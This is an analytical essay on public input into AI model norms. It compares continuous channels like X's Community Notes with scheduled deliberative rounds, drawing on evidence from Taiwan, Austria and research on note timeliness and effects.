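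Social media companies tried a similar approach in the 2010s. Their trust and safety teams wrote global rules, and filters and human reviewers enforced them. Tang points to Myanmar, where Facebook failed to stop military disinformation that fueled attacks on the Rohingya minority. Tang considers Community Notes a better model because volunteers write the notes and people with differing views decide which ones appear.

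Tang thinks AI companies lack attentiveness, or "giving the people real, ongoing power to steer technology." The term comes from care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy concerned with how people notice and meet one another's needs. A consultation every year or two would not be ongoing. People should be able to point out at any time whom a model harms and which needs it fails to meet. Tang and the Oxford researcher Caroline Green write on the website of their Civic AI project that governance should be "a daily capability, not just a periodic vote." They accept that software can help people notice problems but can't replace human judgment.

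Tang proposes assistants adapted to particular communities, alongside public specifications from the large companies, rather than one better rulebook for the whole world. In support, the essay reproduces a chart in which GPT's answers to questions about values resemble local people's answers less the further their culture is from that of the United States. A company that used an open channel to write a single worldwide document would not be following this proposal. If most of its raters were American, a norm could win over both Democrats and Republicans and still suit Taiwan badly.

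### The builders' argument

Keith Coleman, who leads Community Notes at X, and Jay Baxter, the engineer who first led work on its algorithm, make a more practical case. In *The Making of Community Notes*, they and their colleagues recall the problems with fact-checking in 2019. Checks often took days, small teams could review few posts, and many people didn't want a technology or media company deciding what was misleading. Coleman thinks the lack of trust was the most serious problem, because people won't learn much from a label they consider biased, however quickly it appears.

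The Community Notes team tried to earn trust by letting anyone inspect the process. It publishes the code and data, and outsiders have written some of the scoring code. The team chose to use only data it could publish, which ruled out likes and other signs of engagement, so a note's score depends on what contributors do inside Community Notes.

X also has no mechanism for promoting or removing a particular note. In a conversation at the TED conference (Coleman, Baxter and Tang, 2026), Coleman was asked what would happen if a head of state called Elon Musk, X's owner, to complain about one. Coleman replied that such requests do come in, but that X has no way to change a note's status. The team reasons that a bad note reveals a fault in the system, so X should improve the system or take all of it down rather than remove the note, unless the note breaks the platform's own rules. It is unclear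 how far this restrains Musk, since X controls the code.

An AI company that followed the same principle would give up a good deal of power. OpenAI could not have set aside its participants' wish for tailored political content, as it did in 2025, without closing the whole channel. A company would probably have to exclude its hard constraints, such as the ban on help with biological weapons, before opening the channel. That would at least show people which norms they could change.

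Contributors can add notes to any post on X, including Musk's own. After one note, the White House took down its post and issued an updated statement. The equivalent in a norms channel would be a right to challenge any norm that isn't excluded, including norms the company would rather not discuss.

Baxter argues that political division improves the notes. Someone inclined to reject a note will check its sources carefully before calling it helpful, so the notes that both sides accept tend to be accurate. The argument is weaker for norms, because a proposed rule about how to discuss abortion has no sources to check. Its opponents could still help by finding a question where the rule would lead to a bad answer.

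Community Notes contributors judge individual posts, however, while X still writes the platform's rules. By April 2026, X had stopped authors from earning money on posts with notes. It had also begun suspending people from its revenue-sharing program if they posted AI-generated war footage without saying so. The company made both decisions itself. Tang would therefore have the public write general rules, which Community Notes contributors don't do.

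### What an open channel could do better than a round

With an open channel, people can report a problem when they notice it. If a new model starts giving teenagers bad dieting advice a month after a scheduled consultation closes, the next one might be a year away. An open channel also lets people correct its mistakes. Baxter says a wrong note on X attracts many raters, who mark it not helpful until X stops showing it.

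Thousands of people can see the same post on X, but a chatbot's answer usually goes to one person. Someone who gets a bad answer may not know whether anyone else has had the same problem. A norms channel would therefore need a way for people to share and compare answers, or many problems would go unnoticed even though the channel was always open.

A company could also use an open channel to change its norms one at a time, which would make it easier to trace odd behavior to a particular norm. Anthropic's 2023 exercise produced a whole constitution at once, so if the resulting model had behaved oddly, any of dozens of norms could have been the cause. Tang wants companies to publish specifications with a visible history of changes, as programmers do with open-source code. But a company could do that without consulting anyone, and OpenAI already revises its Model Spec often. The benefit of small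 changes therefore supports frequent, public revisions more than it supports public input.

A fixed date gives campaigners something to organize around. If a company announces that the public can vote for two weeks on whether chatbots should recommend medicines, drug companies and patient groups will know when to mobilize their supporters. A continuous channel has no such deadline, and a burst of votes in one week would stand out against months of ordinary activity. This is an advantage only over consultations that anyone can join, because campaigners can't choose who is invited to take part in a random sample.

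The lack of a deadline can also help an attacker, who can choose when to act. At TED, Tang described someone running 5,000 AI accounts, some posing as left-wing and others as right-wing. The accounts behave normally until an election, then fake agreement between the two sides and attach a note to a true post. Baxter listed defenses such as phone verification and comparison with randomly chosen raters, but acknowledged that people are always trying to game the system.

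A permanent record of ratings could show when agreement forms or breaks down. X is testing a related idea with opinions in a pilot that labels posts liked by people with different perspectives. Coleman gave the example of a post about Delta refusing to let members of Congress skip airport security lines until the agency that runs the lines was funded. He says the pilot finds agreement even on subjects as contentious as immigration and taxes, but gives no figures for how often. The pilot is closer to a norms channel than fact-checking is, because people are endorsing opinions.

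With such a record, a company could see support for a norm rise in one group and fall in another. It would still have to find out whether people had changed their minds, since a score can also fall when different people join the channel.

### Turning public input into model behavior

After its work with Anthropic, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) built a prototype that any group can use to shape an open-source model. CIP's *Community Models* explains how it works. Community members propose principles on Polis, such as that the AI should respect local cultural norms, and vote on one another's proposals. The software then uses group-informed consensus to keep only the principles that every opinion group supports.

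Each time someone asks a question, the prototype's model analyzes it in light of the constitution, drafts a reply, checks the draft against the principles and revises it before the user sees it. Anthropic instead used the public's constitution in training. CIP's method seems better suited to continuous input, because a new principle could affect the next answer without another training run. But the extra steps make each answer slower and more expensive.

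CIP describes three trials, with journalists in Sri Lanka, online influencers in Nigeria, and Second Life Project, a community of people returning to society after long prison sentences. Therapists who work for parole departments can pass on what they hear to parole agents, so standard advice can put people in this community at risk. The community's constitution had the model recommend legal counsel before contact with a parole officer. CIP thinks outside experts would probably have missed this need. The trial is a good example of what Tang means by attentiveness.

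All three communities completed a constitution, but their members made little use of the resulting chatbots. CIP concluded that individuals can usually get what they want by prompting an ordinary chatbot. It now thinks shared rules matter more where people can't adjust the system themselves, as with an AI tutor for a whole school district. It also found that people agree on broad values such as fairness more easily than they can describe what a model should do differently. CIP therefore suggests starting with questions that existing models answer badly. Each trial ended with a finished constitution, so none showed whether people would keep proposing and rating principles for years.

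Another approach would use public ratings in the training itself. Developers already use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and training favors answers the reward model scores highly. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) proposes a version called reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree.

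As in X's current system, only people rate the notes that might appear in public. A reward model learns from those ratings to predict how different types of raters would judge a new note. The system uses these predictions to estimate the intercept the note would receive, and the estimate is the reward. The simulated raters are used only to train the AI writer.

The same method could be used to set rewards for a chatbot's answers. An answer that most people on each side liked could then earn a higher reward than one that the larger side loved but the smaller side disliked, even if more people overall approved of the divisive answer.

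Li and colleagues propose a design and a research agenda but report no training run. In April 2026, Baxter was still describing what RLCF would look like. Tang later said that the Community Notes team finds the ratings very useful for training Grok, but gave no results. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains models with a method also called RLCF, but its reward comes from citations. A paper can collect many citations from a single school of thought, so those experiments don't test whether rewarding agreement across groups works.

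Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way might learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, or bland ones that offend nobody. To discourage blandness, they suggest also rewarding notes that use a new style or line of research. A chatbot might similarly learn to give empty answers to divisive questions, because those are often the easiest for both sides to accept.

Another drawback of using RLCF to set norms is that it would change a model's behavior without producing a written rule that people could read or dispute, whereas the principles in Community Models are written in plain language. The company would also have to keep updating the reward model, or the chatbot would go on learning from opinions the public no longer held.

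### The example of Taiwan

Tang's main evidence that attentiveness works comes from Taiwan. In March 2024, Tang opened Facebook and saw an AI-generated Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, giving investment advice in Mandarin. Similar scams were spreading across the country. The government texted 200,000 randomly chosen numbers to ask for help, and 447 people discussed the problem in groups of about ten. According to the AI Frontiers essay, new laws won unanimous support in parliament within months, and the scam ads were gone by 2025.

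The deliberation was a scheduled round. Liu (2024) classifies it in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* as lasting "a single, defined period of time." Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) commissioned it, and MODA's *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* describes one afternoon of online meetings on March 23, 2024. Organizers gave participants a handbook with arguments for and against each proposal. Participants watched two short videos, talked in small groups and questioned eight experts.

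Scam ads were only part of the subject. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists the four discussion questions. They concern government supervision of large platforms and how the platforms should use AI to protect the integrity of information, and none of them mentions advertising.

Tang writes that the participants mirrored the population in age, education, region and occupation. The organizers did select people to match the population by gender, age and place of residence. But fewer than 1% of the text messages led to a valid response, and 88% of the participants had a college education.

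The discussion also changed some opinions. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell from about 83% to 56%, though support for most other proposals moved by less than ten percentage points. There was no comparison group, so something other than the arguments may have contributed. A channel that only collected ratings could easily have recorded the 83% and missed the drop. If the Taiwanese exercise succeeded because people heard from experts and one another, Community Notes does not reproduce what made it succeed.

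It is also uncertain how much the deliberation achieved. Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024) reports that the cabinet approved an anti-fraud package on May 9, less than seven weeks after the meeting. Legislators passed it on July 12, according to Taiwan News. The process was fast, but MODA says only that the participants' views were in line with the draft law, which doesn't show how much they shaped it.

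The ads did not disappear in 2025. Taiwan News reports that Facebook removed more than 38,000 scam ads in the first quarter alone. Elsewhere, Tang gives a more modest figure, a fall of over 94% in deepfake investment scams during 2025. MODA's *United Against Fraud* (2026) also supports a large decline. The ministry's scans found 77,484 high-risk financial ads in the worst week of 2024 and an average of about 388 a week in June 2026. Comparing an average with the worst week exaggerates the change, but the fall is still large. The law, the platforms' own enforcement and public reporting may all have contributed.

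Taiwan has an always-open channel, but it works differently from Community Notes. In September 2024, MODA launched Fraudbuster, a website where anyone can report suspected scams. By mid-July 2026, it had received 1.1 million reports, and officials had confirmed about half of them as fraud. Eight people had each sent more than 10,000 reports. The site is good evidence that the public will keep reporting problems for almost two years. It is weaker evidence that the public can make the rules, because officials judge the reports and the law defines fraud.

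Tang's fuller account of the 2024 exercise, in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, makes it look more like a combination of the two approaches. Tang writes that anyone could use Polis to help set the agenda, including people not selected for the discussions. The 447 randomly selected participants then deliberated on the proposals in a closed setting.

This suggests a reply to the objection that Tang's best example was a scheduled event. The AI Frontiers essay says that platforms such as Polis need oversight by representative citizen bodies. A randomly selected panel could meet every few months to review the threshold, who had been rating norms and what the channel had promoted. After deliberating, 79% of the Taiwanese participants supported a similar idea, in which an independent, representative group of citizens would oversee fact-checking.

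The reply is good, but it is hard to reconcile with the builders' defense of Community Notes. If the panel could reject a particular norm, the channel would have an override button after all, though citizens would control it. A panel that could change only the channel's general rules might have to leave a harmful norm in force until it fixed the system or shut it down. Taiwan's experience can't show which would work better, because the 447 participants advised a ministry for an afternoon and had no permanent channel to oversee.

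## The case for scheduled rounds, and for combining the two

Taiwan's 2024 meeting was a deliberative poll, a method that the American political scientist James Fishkin introduced. A random sample of the public answers the same questions before and after learning about a subject and discussing it. The purpose is to find out what people would think if they had a better chance to consider the issue, whereas an ordinary poll records their first reactions. Citizens' assemblies have the same purpose, but they usually meet several times and write recommendations.

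Many AI norms seem to need this kind of thought. Someone may immediately say that a chatbot should alert the police when a user describes a violent plan, then hesitate after learning how many such users are writing novels. Revel and Pénigaud consider Polis and Community Notes only minimally reflective, because participants do little more than rate one another's short texts.

### Why supporters of rounds distrust open channels

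Fishkin argues that a deliberation can show what the public would think only if its participants are "as representative as possible in both demographics and attitudes." An open channel can't ensure this, because people choose whether to join.

A bigger crowd doesn't correct for differences in who chooses to join. Suppose half a country wants chatbots to give medical advice freely and the other half wants strict limits, but people in the first half are four times as likely to join the channel. About 80% of participants will then favor free advice, whether 500 people join or 500,000. A random sample of 1,000 people would usually come within about three percentage points of the true 50%.

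Bridging partly answers this objection, since the larger group can't win by numbers alone. But a group can't block a proposal if none of its members take part. Even if a few cautious people join, they may be less cautious than those who don't, and their agreement would then make a proposal look more acceptable than it is.

Random selection has a weaker version of the same problem, since people can decline an invitation. The Austrian state of Vorarlberg has held small citizens' councils since 2006. According to Demokratiezentrum Wien's *MANTA Compendium* (2024), a collection of Austrian case studies, the state sends about 600 letters to recruit 30 people, and women under 30 are the hardest to reach.

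Austria's national climate assembly of 2022, the Klimarat, tried harder to correct for this. The national statistics office sent letters to 1,003 randomly chosen residents, checked which groups had been slow to volunteer, and sent another 1,000 letters weighted toward those groups. The members matched the population well in gender, education and income, but not in their opinions about the climate. Praprotnik, Ingruber and colleagues (2022) found in *Evaluation Report of the Austrian ‘Klimarat’* that 59% of members were very worried about climate change when the assembly began, compared with roughly a quarter of the public. They recommend that organizers of future assemblies also select people by their attitude to the topic, as Fishkin's standard requires.

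A company could do this for AI by asking everyone it invites how much they use chatbots and how much they trust them, then filling places so that the panel matches the public on both. It could also give more weight to answers from people in underrepresented groups. An open channel could collect the same information, but its volunteers might not give it, and weighting can't represent a group that nobody in the channel belongs to.

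Rounds also make answers easier to compare. Everyone in a round can answer the same questions, whereas in an open channel each person rates a different handful of proposals from a growing list. The company can also repeat the same questions a year later. If support for a norm rises from 40% to 55% between two good samples, the company can be fairly confident that opinion has changed.

### What deliberation adds

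Klimarat members spent six weekends on the subject. In the evaluators' survey, 91% said they had learned a lot from the scientists' lectures. The share who fully agreed that humans cause climate change rose from 67% to 81%, though most members did not change their positions.

Nearly half the members thought six weekends was too little time, and none thought it was too much. People who volunteer for an open channel are unlikely to give it that much time, and a rating takes only seconds.

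But whoever chooses the lecturers can influence the result. In the same survey, 16% of members said they had felt pressure to see climate change from a certain perspective. The risk would be greater if an AI company ran the panel, because its staff know the most about its models and have a stake in the panel's decisions. The company would need to let outsiders choose at least some of the experts.

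### A date and a reply

A round ends on a known day with a finished text. The company can answer that text point by point, and anyone can compare it with the next version of the company's rules. The scores in an open channel are never final, so a company can always say it is waiting to see how opinion develops.

Supporters of assemblies care a great deal about whether decision-makers respond to the results. In Vorarlberg, official guidelines require a response to each council. A privately organized Austrian assembly on the future of democracy had no such requirement in 2021. Its organizers invited every member of parliament to hear the results, but most did not answer, and policymakers adopted nothing.

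Griessler and Stack (2025), in *Machen Bürgerinnenräte einen Unterschied*, compared climate assemblies in France, Ireland, Germany and Scotland. They found that the assemblies affected policy in three of the four countries, and list the connection between the assembly and politicians among the factors that made a difference.

An official response to public input can still disappoint. Austria's climate assembly, the Klimarat, delivered 93 recommendations in July 2022, and the government published a long response on November 28. The Austrian climate research network CCCA shared a critical assessment of that response from experts who had advised the assembly (CCCA, 2022).

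Bettina Reiter, who helped organize the 2021 assembly on democracy, worries that politicians who commission assemblies will hear only the results that justify their plans. She suggests that politicians instead propose solutions for citizens to judge. An AI company might be even more tempted to listen selectively, since the public can't vote it out. Under Reiter's arrangement, it would have to submit its draft norms to a panel before adopting them.

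### What rounds cost

The most obvious drawback of scheduled rounds is delay. If concerns arise evenly over time, the average wait for the next round to begin is half the interval between rounds, or six months if a company holds one round a year. People then have to wait for the round to produce an answer. More than ten months passed between the Klimarat's first weekend and the government's reply, so with annual rounds of that length, the average total wait would be about 16 months.

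A company could work much faster than a national government, and Taiwan's deliberation took a single afternoon. But concerns about AI don't arise evenly, and many will appear in the weeks after a new model comes out. If the company has just finished a round, almost all of those will wait nearly the full interval before the next one.

The organizer also decides what the participants discuss. Revel and Pénigaud point out that deliberative polls improve people's opinions about a fixed set of options but don't let them consider others. For example, a company could ask people how its chatbot should talk about elections without ever asking whether it should collect data from children.

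Leaving the agenda open can be worse. The organizers of the assembly on democracy wanted the ten participants to raise their own concerns. In a day and a half, the group discussed climate change, health care, education, the media and more. The main result was a wish for more political participation, which is too general for politicians to act on.

Campaigners can't pack a randomly selected panel, but if the date is fixed, they know when to run advertisements and lobby the people who write the briefing material. Trying to influence a panel doesn't always work. The Klimarat gave one weekend's program largely to interest groups and political parties, and the members the evaluators interviewed described most of the politicians as arrogant and uninterested.

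Rounds also need a large staff. Ecolecon's *Climate assemblies* puts the Klimarat's facilitation and organization team at about 30 people, for an assembly of fewer than 100. This makes it hard to shorten the wait by holding rounds more often.

### Combining the two

Each method makes up for the other's weaknesses. A combined design would use an open channel to find and rank issues, then a sampled panel to settle them at fixed times.

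*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) traces this division of labor to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He described public life as having an informal track, where people argue freely and raise problems, and a formal track, where institutions such as parliaments and courts make decisions. Goldberg and colleagues see Polis and similar tools as part of the informal track. Governments that use these tools in formal decisions usually combine them with in-person meetings.

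Revel and Pénigaud reach a similar view by a different argument. They doubt that a public has a single will that software could discover, because what people say they want depends partly on how they are asked. They therefore favor using a ranking of opinions to guide discussion and warn against using it to make binding decisions.

Vorarlberg has run a simple version of the combination since 2013. Any 1,000 residents, Austrian citizens or not, can sign a petition to demand a citizens' council on a subject within the state's powers. A state office helps the petitioners word the question, ideally before they collect signatures, then draws the members at random. Residents had used this right five times by mid-2023, on land use, agriculture, climate change, elections and care work. The threshold is low enough that one woman reached it with the help of two friends.

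Vorarlberg's councils also show a drawback of requiring unanimous consent. They aim for about ten results, and they rewrite or drop any that a member opposes. Demokratiezentrum Wien notes that the results tend to be rather generic, because specific proposals attract more objections. A panel that needs unanimous consent can therefore end up with the same vague norms as a bridging algorithm. To settle a real dispute, a panel has to be able to decide by a vote.

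A combined system for AI norms might let people propose and rate norms all year, while software ranks the proposals by agreement across opposed groups. Every six months, a new randomly selected panel would receive the ten highest-ranked proposals, along with a few widely supported complaints for which nobody has found a bridging answer. Without those complaints, the panel would never see the questions that most need a decision. The panel would hear from experts, vote, and publish its reasons. The company would then have 60 days to adopt each recommendation or explain publicly why it won't.

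Taiwan's consultation on Uber followed a similar order, though without a random panel. Polis was one of several tools that vTaiwan used. The statements that both opinion groups supported helped set the agenda for a livestreamed meeting of officials, Uber, taxi representatives and other interested parties. The government then wrote the regulations. Gelauff calls vTaiwan perhaps the most cited use of Polis in popular writing, but its effect on the regulations is hard to measure. Officials kept the final decision, and the companies and drivers could also lobby them directly, so the rules could resemble the votes for other reasons.

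### Austria's attempt to connect a crowd to an assembly

The Klimarat is a better documented test. It began in June 2020, when 380,590 people signed a petition for a citizens' assembly and other climate measures. Parliament agreed the following March, and about 80 randomly selected residents met from January to June 2022 to propose ways of making Austria climate-neutral by 2040.

*Creating an online conversation between a nation and a mini-public*, by Andy Paice and Martin Rausch, who brought Polis into the process, describes how it was used. The five Polis conversations covered energy, housing, mobility, food and land use, and production and consumption. They were open for only 12 days, between the fourth and fifth weekends. By then the members had drafted many of their ideas, and the members supplied about 20 statements for each conversation. The public could vote on these and, for the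 first nine days, add its own.

Austria's largest tabloid put the conversations on its front page the day they opened. Between 5,000 and 6,000 people took part, casting about 833,000 votes and submitting 5,761 statements. Gewessler (2022), the climate minister, told parliament that setting up the survey cost €15,000, and also confirmed that the assembly's members would decide which results to use.

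The public's statements soon outnumbered the assembly's by more than 50 to one. Members had shared the link with friends to get their opinions, and some of the friends complained that they had to vote on hundreds of statements before reaching one from the assembly. So the organizers moved the assembly's statements to the front of the queue, which they admit slightly distorted how Polis grouped the voters.

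Members then had little time for the results. Voting ended on a Sunday, the organizers sent out summaries on Thursday, and the members' next weekend of meetings began that Saturday. In one session of less than four hours, the working groups had to consider both the public's votes and the scientists' comments on their draft recommendations. Many groups gave priority to the scientists' comments and hardly looked at the votes.

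Some members also doubted that the votes meant much. The organizers had collected no demographic data, and in all five conversations the group favoring stronger climate measures was much larger than the group skeptical of them. Paice and Rausch reply that the opinion groups were real whatever their exact sizes. This is a fair defense of using Polis to learn what people disagree about, but a panel still wouldn't know how many people outside the channel would accept a proposal.

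Praprotnik and colleagues interviewed eight members, who liked the idea of involving the public but all criticized how it worked. They found that even reading the contributions took far too much time. Eight people are a small sample, but Paice and Rausch, who had every reason to defend the experiment, also concluded that it did not fulfill its potential.

It had some value. Several working groups found it reassuring to see how much support their ideas had, and one turned a cluster of public suggestions into a formal recommendation. The assembly also took positions on questions that had divided the Polis voters. For example, it recommended lower speed limits and tight restrictions on advertising for products that harm the climate. A bridging rule alone would probably have left both questions open. But since the members were more worried about the climate than the public was, a more representative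 panel might have decided differently.

The Klimarat reversed the order that the combined design requires. The assembly wrote the proposals, and the crowd commented on them late, when members had little time or wish to change course. Paice and Rausch now think it might have been better to run Polis much earlier, to collect ideas and reveal tensions. The Klimarat is therefore weak evidence against letting a crowd set the agenda, but good evidence that a panel will ignore the crowd's work if it arrives late and in bulk.

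The second problem would be larger for an AI company, because a channel open all year could produce far more than 5,761 statements. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that a thorough analysis of a single online dialogue takes dozens of hours. A language model could do the summarizing, but supplying the model would give the company influence over what the panel saw.

People also have little experience running Polis without an end date. Gelauff found that the vast majority of conversations in the data had one clear peak of activity. In practice, most were rounds that anyone could join.

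### Where the positions disagree

Supporters of open channels and supporters of scheduled rounds differ in their values and in what they expect to happen. The success of the combined design also depends on whose expectations are right. For example, if a small organized group can control the channel's ranking, it can also control what the panel discusses.

| Question of fact | Supporters of an open channel expect | Supporters of rounds expect |
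|---|---|---|
| Speed: how soon does a new concern change a norm? | Agreement can form within days of a problem appearing. | Few proposals win agreement quickly, and the company still has to act on them. |
| Stability: do results change for good reasons? | Scores follow changes in public opinion. | Scores also move when different people take part. |
| Divided questions: can bridging settle them? | Someone will find wording that both sides accept. | Some disputes have no such wording, so somebody has to decide. |
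| The crowd: does it matter who joins? | Agreement between opposed groups makes up for an unbalanced crowd. | Volunteers can't speak for people who stay away. |
| Manipulation: which method is harder to cheat? | A long public record exposes sudden campaigns. | Patient attackers can blend in with volunteers but can't choose to join a random sample. |
| Order effects: do early votes shape the outcome? | Later votes correct early accidents. | Early proposals get more attention and influence what comes after them. |
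| Control: can the company steer the result? | Public code and data make interference visible. | The company can still change the code or ignore the result. |

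## Whether continuous input is faster

An open channel accepts complaints at any hour but can still take a long time to produce an answer. The best evidence on this delay comes from Community Notes, where estimates range from six hours to more than two weeks, mainly because researchers measure between different start and end points.

### How long a note takes to appear

Suppose the false post about the city's libraries goes up at midnight. A contributor writes a note at nine in the morning, and by three in the afternoon enough raters have agreed for X to show it. Two weeks later, X locks the note's status. Researchers could reasonably measure the delay from the writing of the note to its display (six hours), from the post to the note's display (15 hours), or until the status is locked (14 days).

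*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) studied Community Notes written on X between January 2023 and May 2025. Notes that reached Helpful status did so a median of 6.2 hours after they were written. The median time from the original post to its first Helpful note was 15.3 hours. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), a study for the research organization ISD, found a similar median of 15.6 hours for the year to March 2025.

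The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) gives a much longer delay. It reported in 2025 that the time from submitting a note to publishing it "in a definite way" had fallen from more than 100 days in 2022 to an average of 14 days. The 14 days match X's status lock, so DDIA probably measured how long a note's status took to become final, which can be long after readers first see the note. The lock could also explain the 2022 figure. X introduced it in January 2023 and applied it to older notes, so a note from mid-2022 would have had no final status for months. If so, the drop came from a new rule and doesn't show that raters became faster.

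Averages are also much longer than medians because a few notes take days or weeks. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that posts waited 65.7 hours on average for a Helpful note, more than four times the median. All these figures leave out the large majority of notes, which never become Helpful. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) likewise measures the time to a status only for notes that reached one.

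The delay can be longer in a crisis. After hurricanes Helene and Milton struck the United States in 2024, de la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about the storms. Only five got a visible note, after about 46 hours. They call this figure an average in one place and a median in another, but five posts are too few for a reliable estimate of either. The low coverage is more informative. Half of the other posts had at least one proposed note that raters hadn't approved. An open channel can therefore fall behind when many problems arise at once, as they might after a company releases a new model.

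### Where the time goes

Until recently, most of the delay came before anyone wrote a note. The averages from Razuvayevskaya and colleagues suggest that about two-thirds of the wait came before the note was written, although the two averages cover slightly different sets of notes. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a similar pattern in 30,000 notes on health. The median time to a post's first note was 10.4 hours, and raters took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict.

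AI note writers have since changed the first part. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, the Community Notes team's AI writer proposed its note first on 60% of the posts where someone else also proposed one. In September 2026, X was showing 86% more new Helpful notes a day than a year earlier.

The number of ratings has not kept up with the number of notes. In *Community Notes Across Platforms*, Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) compared the second half of 2025 with the first half of 2026. The number of notes rose by 59% but total ratings hardly changed, so ratings per note fell by 35%. They warn that collecting ratings may increasingly become the bottleneck.

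There is no comparable public figure for X's overall delay in 2026, but a study by Arora and colleagues gives some indication. They took claims that had received Helpful notes on X in the last week of May and looked for them on Bluesky, a rival network. When a Bluesky post appeared before the note was ready, the median time from the post to the note was about half a day. The wait was usually slightly longer for the matching post on X, so the typical delay there was probably still at least half a day for claims that spread to both networks.

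### What a late note can still do

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, followed 237,180 English posts from October 2022 to June 2024. Posts that eventually got a visible note received half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours, on average, but the median note appeared after 18.1 hours.

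To measure a note's effect once it appeared, Chuai and colleagues paired each post that had one with a post whose proposed notes X never showed, matching them on features such as the author's followers and the topic. Reposts usually slow down as a post ages, even without a note, so the researchers compared how much reposting fell in each group. The extra fall among posts with notes was 61.2%. It grew from 36.3% in the first hour to 67.4% in the twelfth. The study's preprint, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), gave 62.0%, which other writers often quote.

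Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received a Helpful note. For each post that received one, they built a synthetic control, a weighted average of posts without a visible note. They chose the weights so that the control's views, likes, replies and reposts closely followed those of the real post until the note appeared. Any later gap between the two is an estimate of the note's effect.

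Over the next 48 hours, notes reduced new reposts by 46.1% and new likes by 44.1%. New replies fell by 21.9% and new views by 13.5%, so notes discouraged people from endorsing a post more than they kept people from seeing it.

The two estimates for reposts conflict less than they seem. When applied to the same four months of 2023, Chuai and colleagues' method gives reductions of 46% to 55%. Their overall figure is higher because notes had a larger effect in later months. Neither team could assign notes at random, so posts with and without notes may have differed in ways the researchers missed. But the agreement between two different methods makes a large effect more credible.

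The effect on a post's total engagement is much smaller, because a note can't undo earlier sharing. Slaughter and colleagues estimate that the average post in their study would have received 2,234 reposts without a note, about 1,670 of them before the note appeared. The note cut the remaining 560 or so to about 300, which reduced total reposts by only 11.6%. Total likes fell by 13.3%. Chuai and colleagues similarly found that notes prevented only 14.9% of all reposts in the first 36 hours.

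Speed makes a large difference to these totals. The fastest quarter of notes, which arrived within about 12 hours, reduced total reposts by 24.9%, while the slowest quarter, which took 47 hours or more, reduced them by 0.1%. These late notes may have drawn attention to old posts, since new views rose by 13.6%. Chuai and colleagues estimate that showing every note two hours after its post would have cut total reposts by 52.3%.

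A misleading post does most of its damage early, but a bad AI norm usually keeps doing harm for as long as it stays in place. A chatbot that gives teenagers bad dieting advice, for example, may do so every day until the company corrects it. If the problem would otherwise last a year and affect the same number of people each day, a correction after six months still prevents half the harm. Slow correction is therefore more useful for norms than for posts. The exception is a problem tied to a date. If a chatbot gives people the wrong voter registration deadline, a correction after the real deadline comes too late.

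### Which delay matters for AI norms

For an open channel to change a model's behavior, someone has to notice a problem and propose a norm, other people have to rate it, and its score has to pass the threshold. The company then has to adopt the norm and release a model that follows it. Evidence from Community Notes covers only the steps up to the threshold, because once a note passes, software can show it without a manager's approval or any retraining.

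Noticing problems earlier means sorting through more false alarms. X gives AI note writers lists of posts that may need a note, which Miller and colleagues describe. The smallest list contains posts for which several users have explicitly requested a note. It receives about 430 posts a day, at a median age of ten hours. The largest also includes posts with much weaker evidence, such as one user asking Grok whether a claim is true. It receives more than 24,000 posts a day, at a median age of about three hours, but most don't need a note. An AI company would face the same choice between acting on a single complaint and waiting for several.

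Ratings of proposed norms would probably take longer to collect than ratings of notes on X. A rater can often check a note by following its link, but judging a norm means imagining how a model would apply it in many different conversations. A language model could draft a proposed norm in minutes, but people would still need time to rate it.

Reusing earlier agreements could save some of that time. Arora and colleagues found that 41% of the claims in their sample also appeared on Bluesky, and almost half of the matching posts appeared after X already had a Helpful note on the subject. Similarly, a complaint about a chatbot may concern a norm that the public has already approved but the model isn't following. The company then needs to fix the model, but it doesn't need another vote. Matching old answers to new cases is hard, though. When Arora and colleagues tested an automatic system, 27%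 of the matches they checked were wrong. In one kind of error, the system applied a note about today's temperature to a forecast for tomorrow. A norm written for one situation could likewise be wrong for another.

Passing the threshold doesn't have to take long once the ratings exist, since software can recalculate the scores every few hours. But a company might want a score to stay above the threshold for a few weeks before acting, in case the agreement doesn't last.

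Adoption and release could easily take longer than all the earlier steps. The company has to check a new norm against its other norms, test how models interpret it, and often train a model on it. It could move faster by adding the norm to the instructions its model receives with every conversation, or by having the model check its drafts against the norm, as in the Collective Intelligence Project's prototype. Each method takes the same time whether the proposal came from an open channel or a scheduled round.

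### An illustrative comparison

This comparison assumes that concerns arise evenly through the year and that adoption and release together take three months, about as far ahead as OpenAI writes its Model Spec. It also assumes that a proposal in the open channel takes two weeks to win agreement, about 20 times the median delay on X, and that the consultation rounds and the combined design's panel meetings take negligible time. The comparison covers only proposals that succeed and measures time from when someone has noticed the problem.

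| Design | Average wait for a public decision | Adoption and release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round a year | 6 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| Four rounds a year | 1.5 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| Open channel, with a panel every six months | 3.5 months | 3 months | 6.5 months |
| Open channel alone | 0.5 months | 3 months | 3.5 months |

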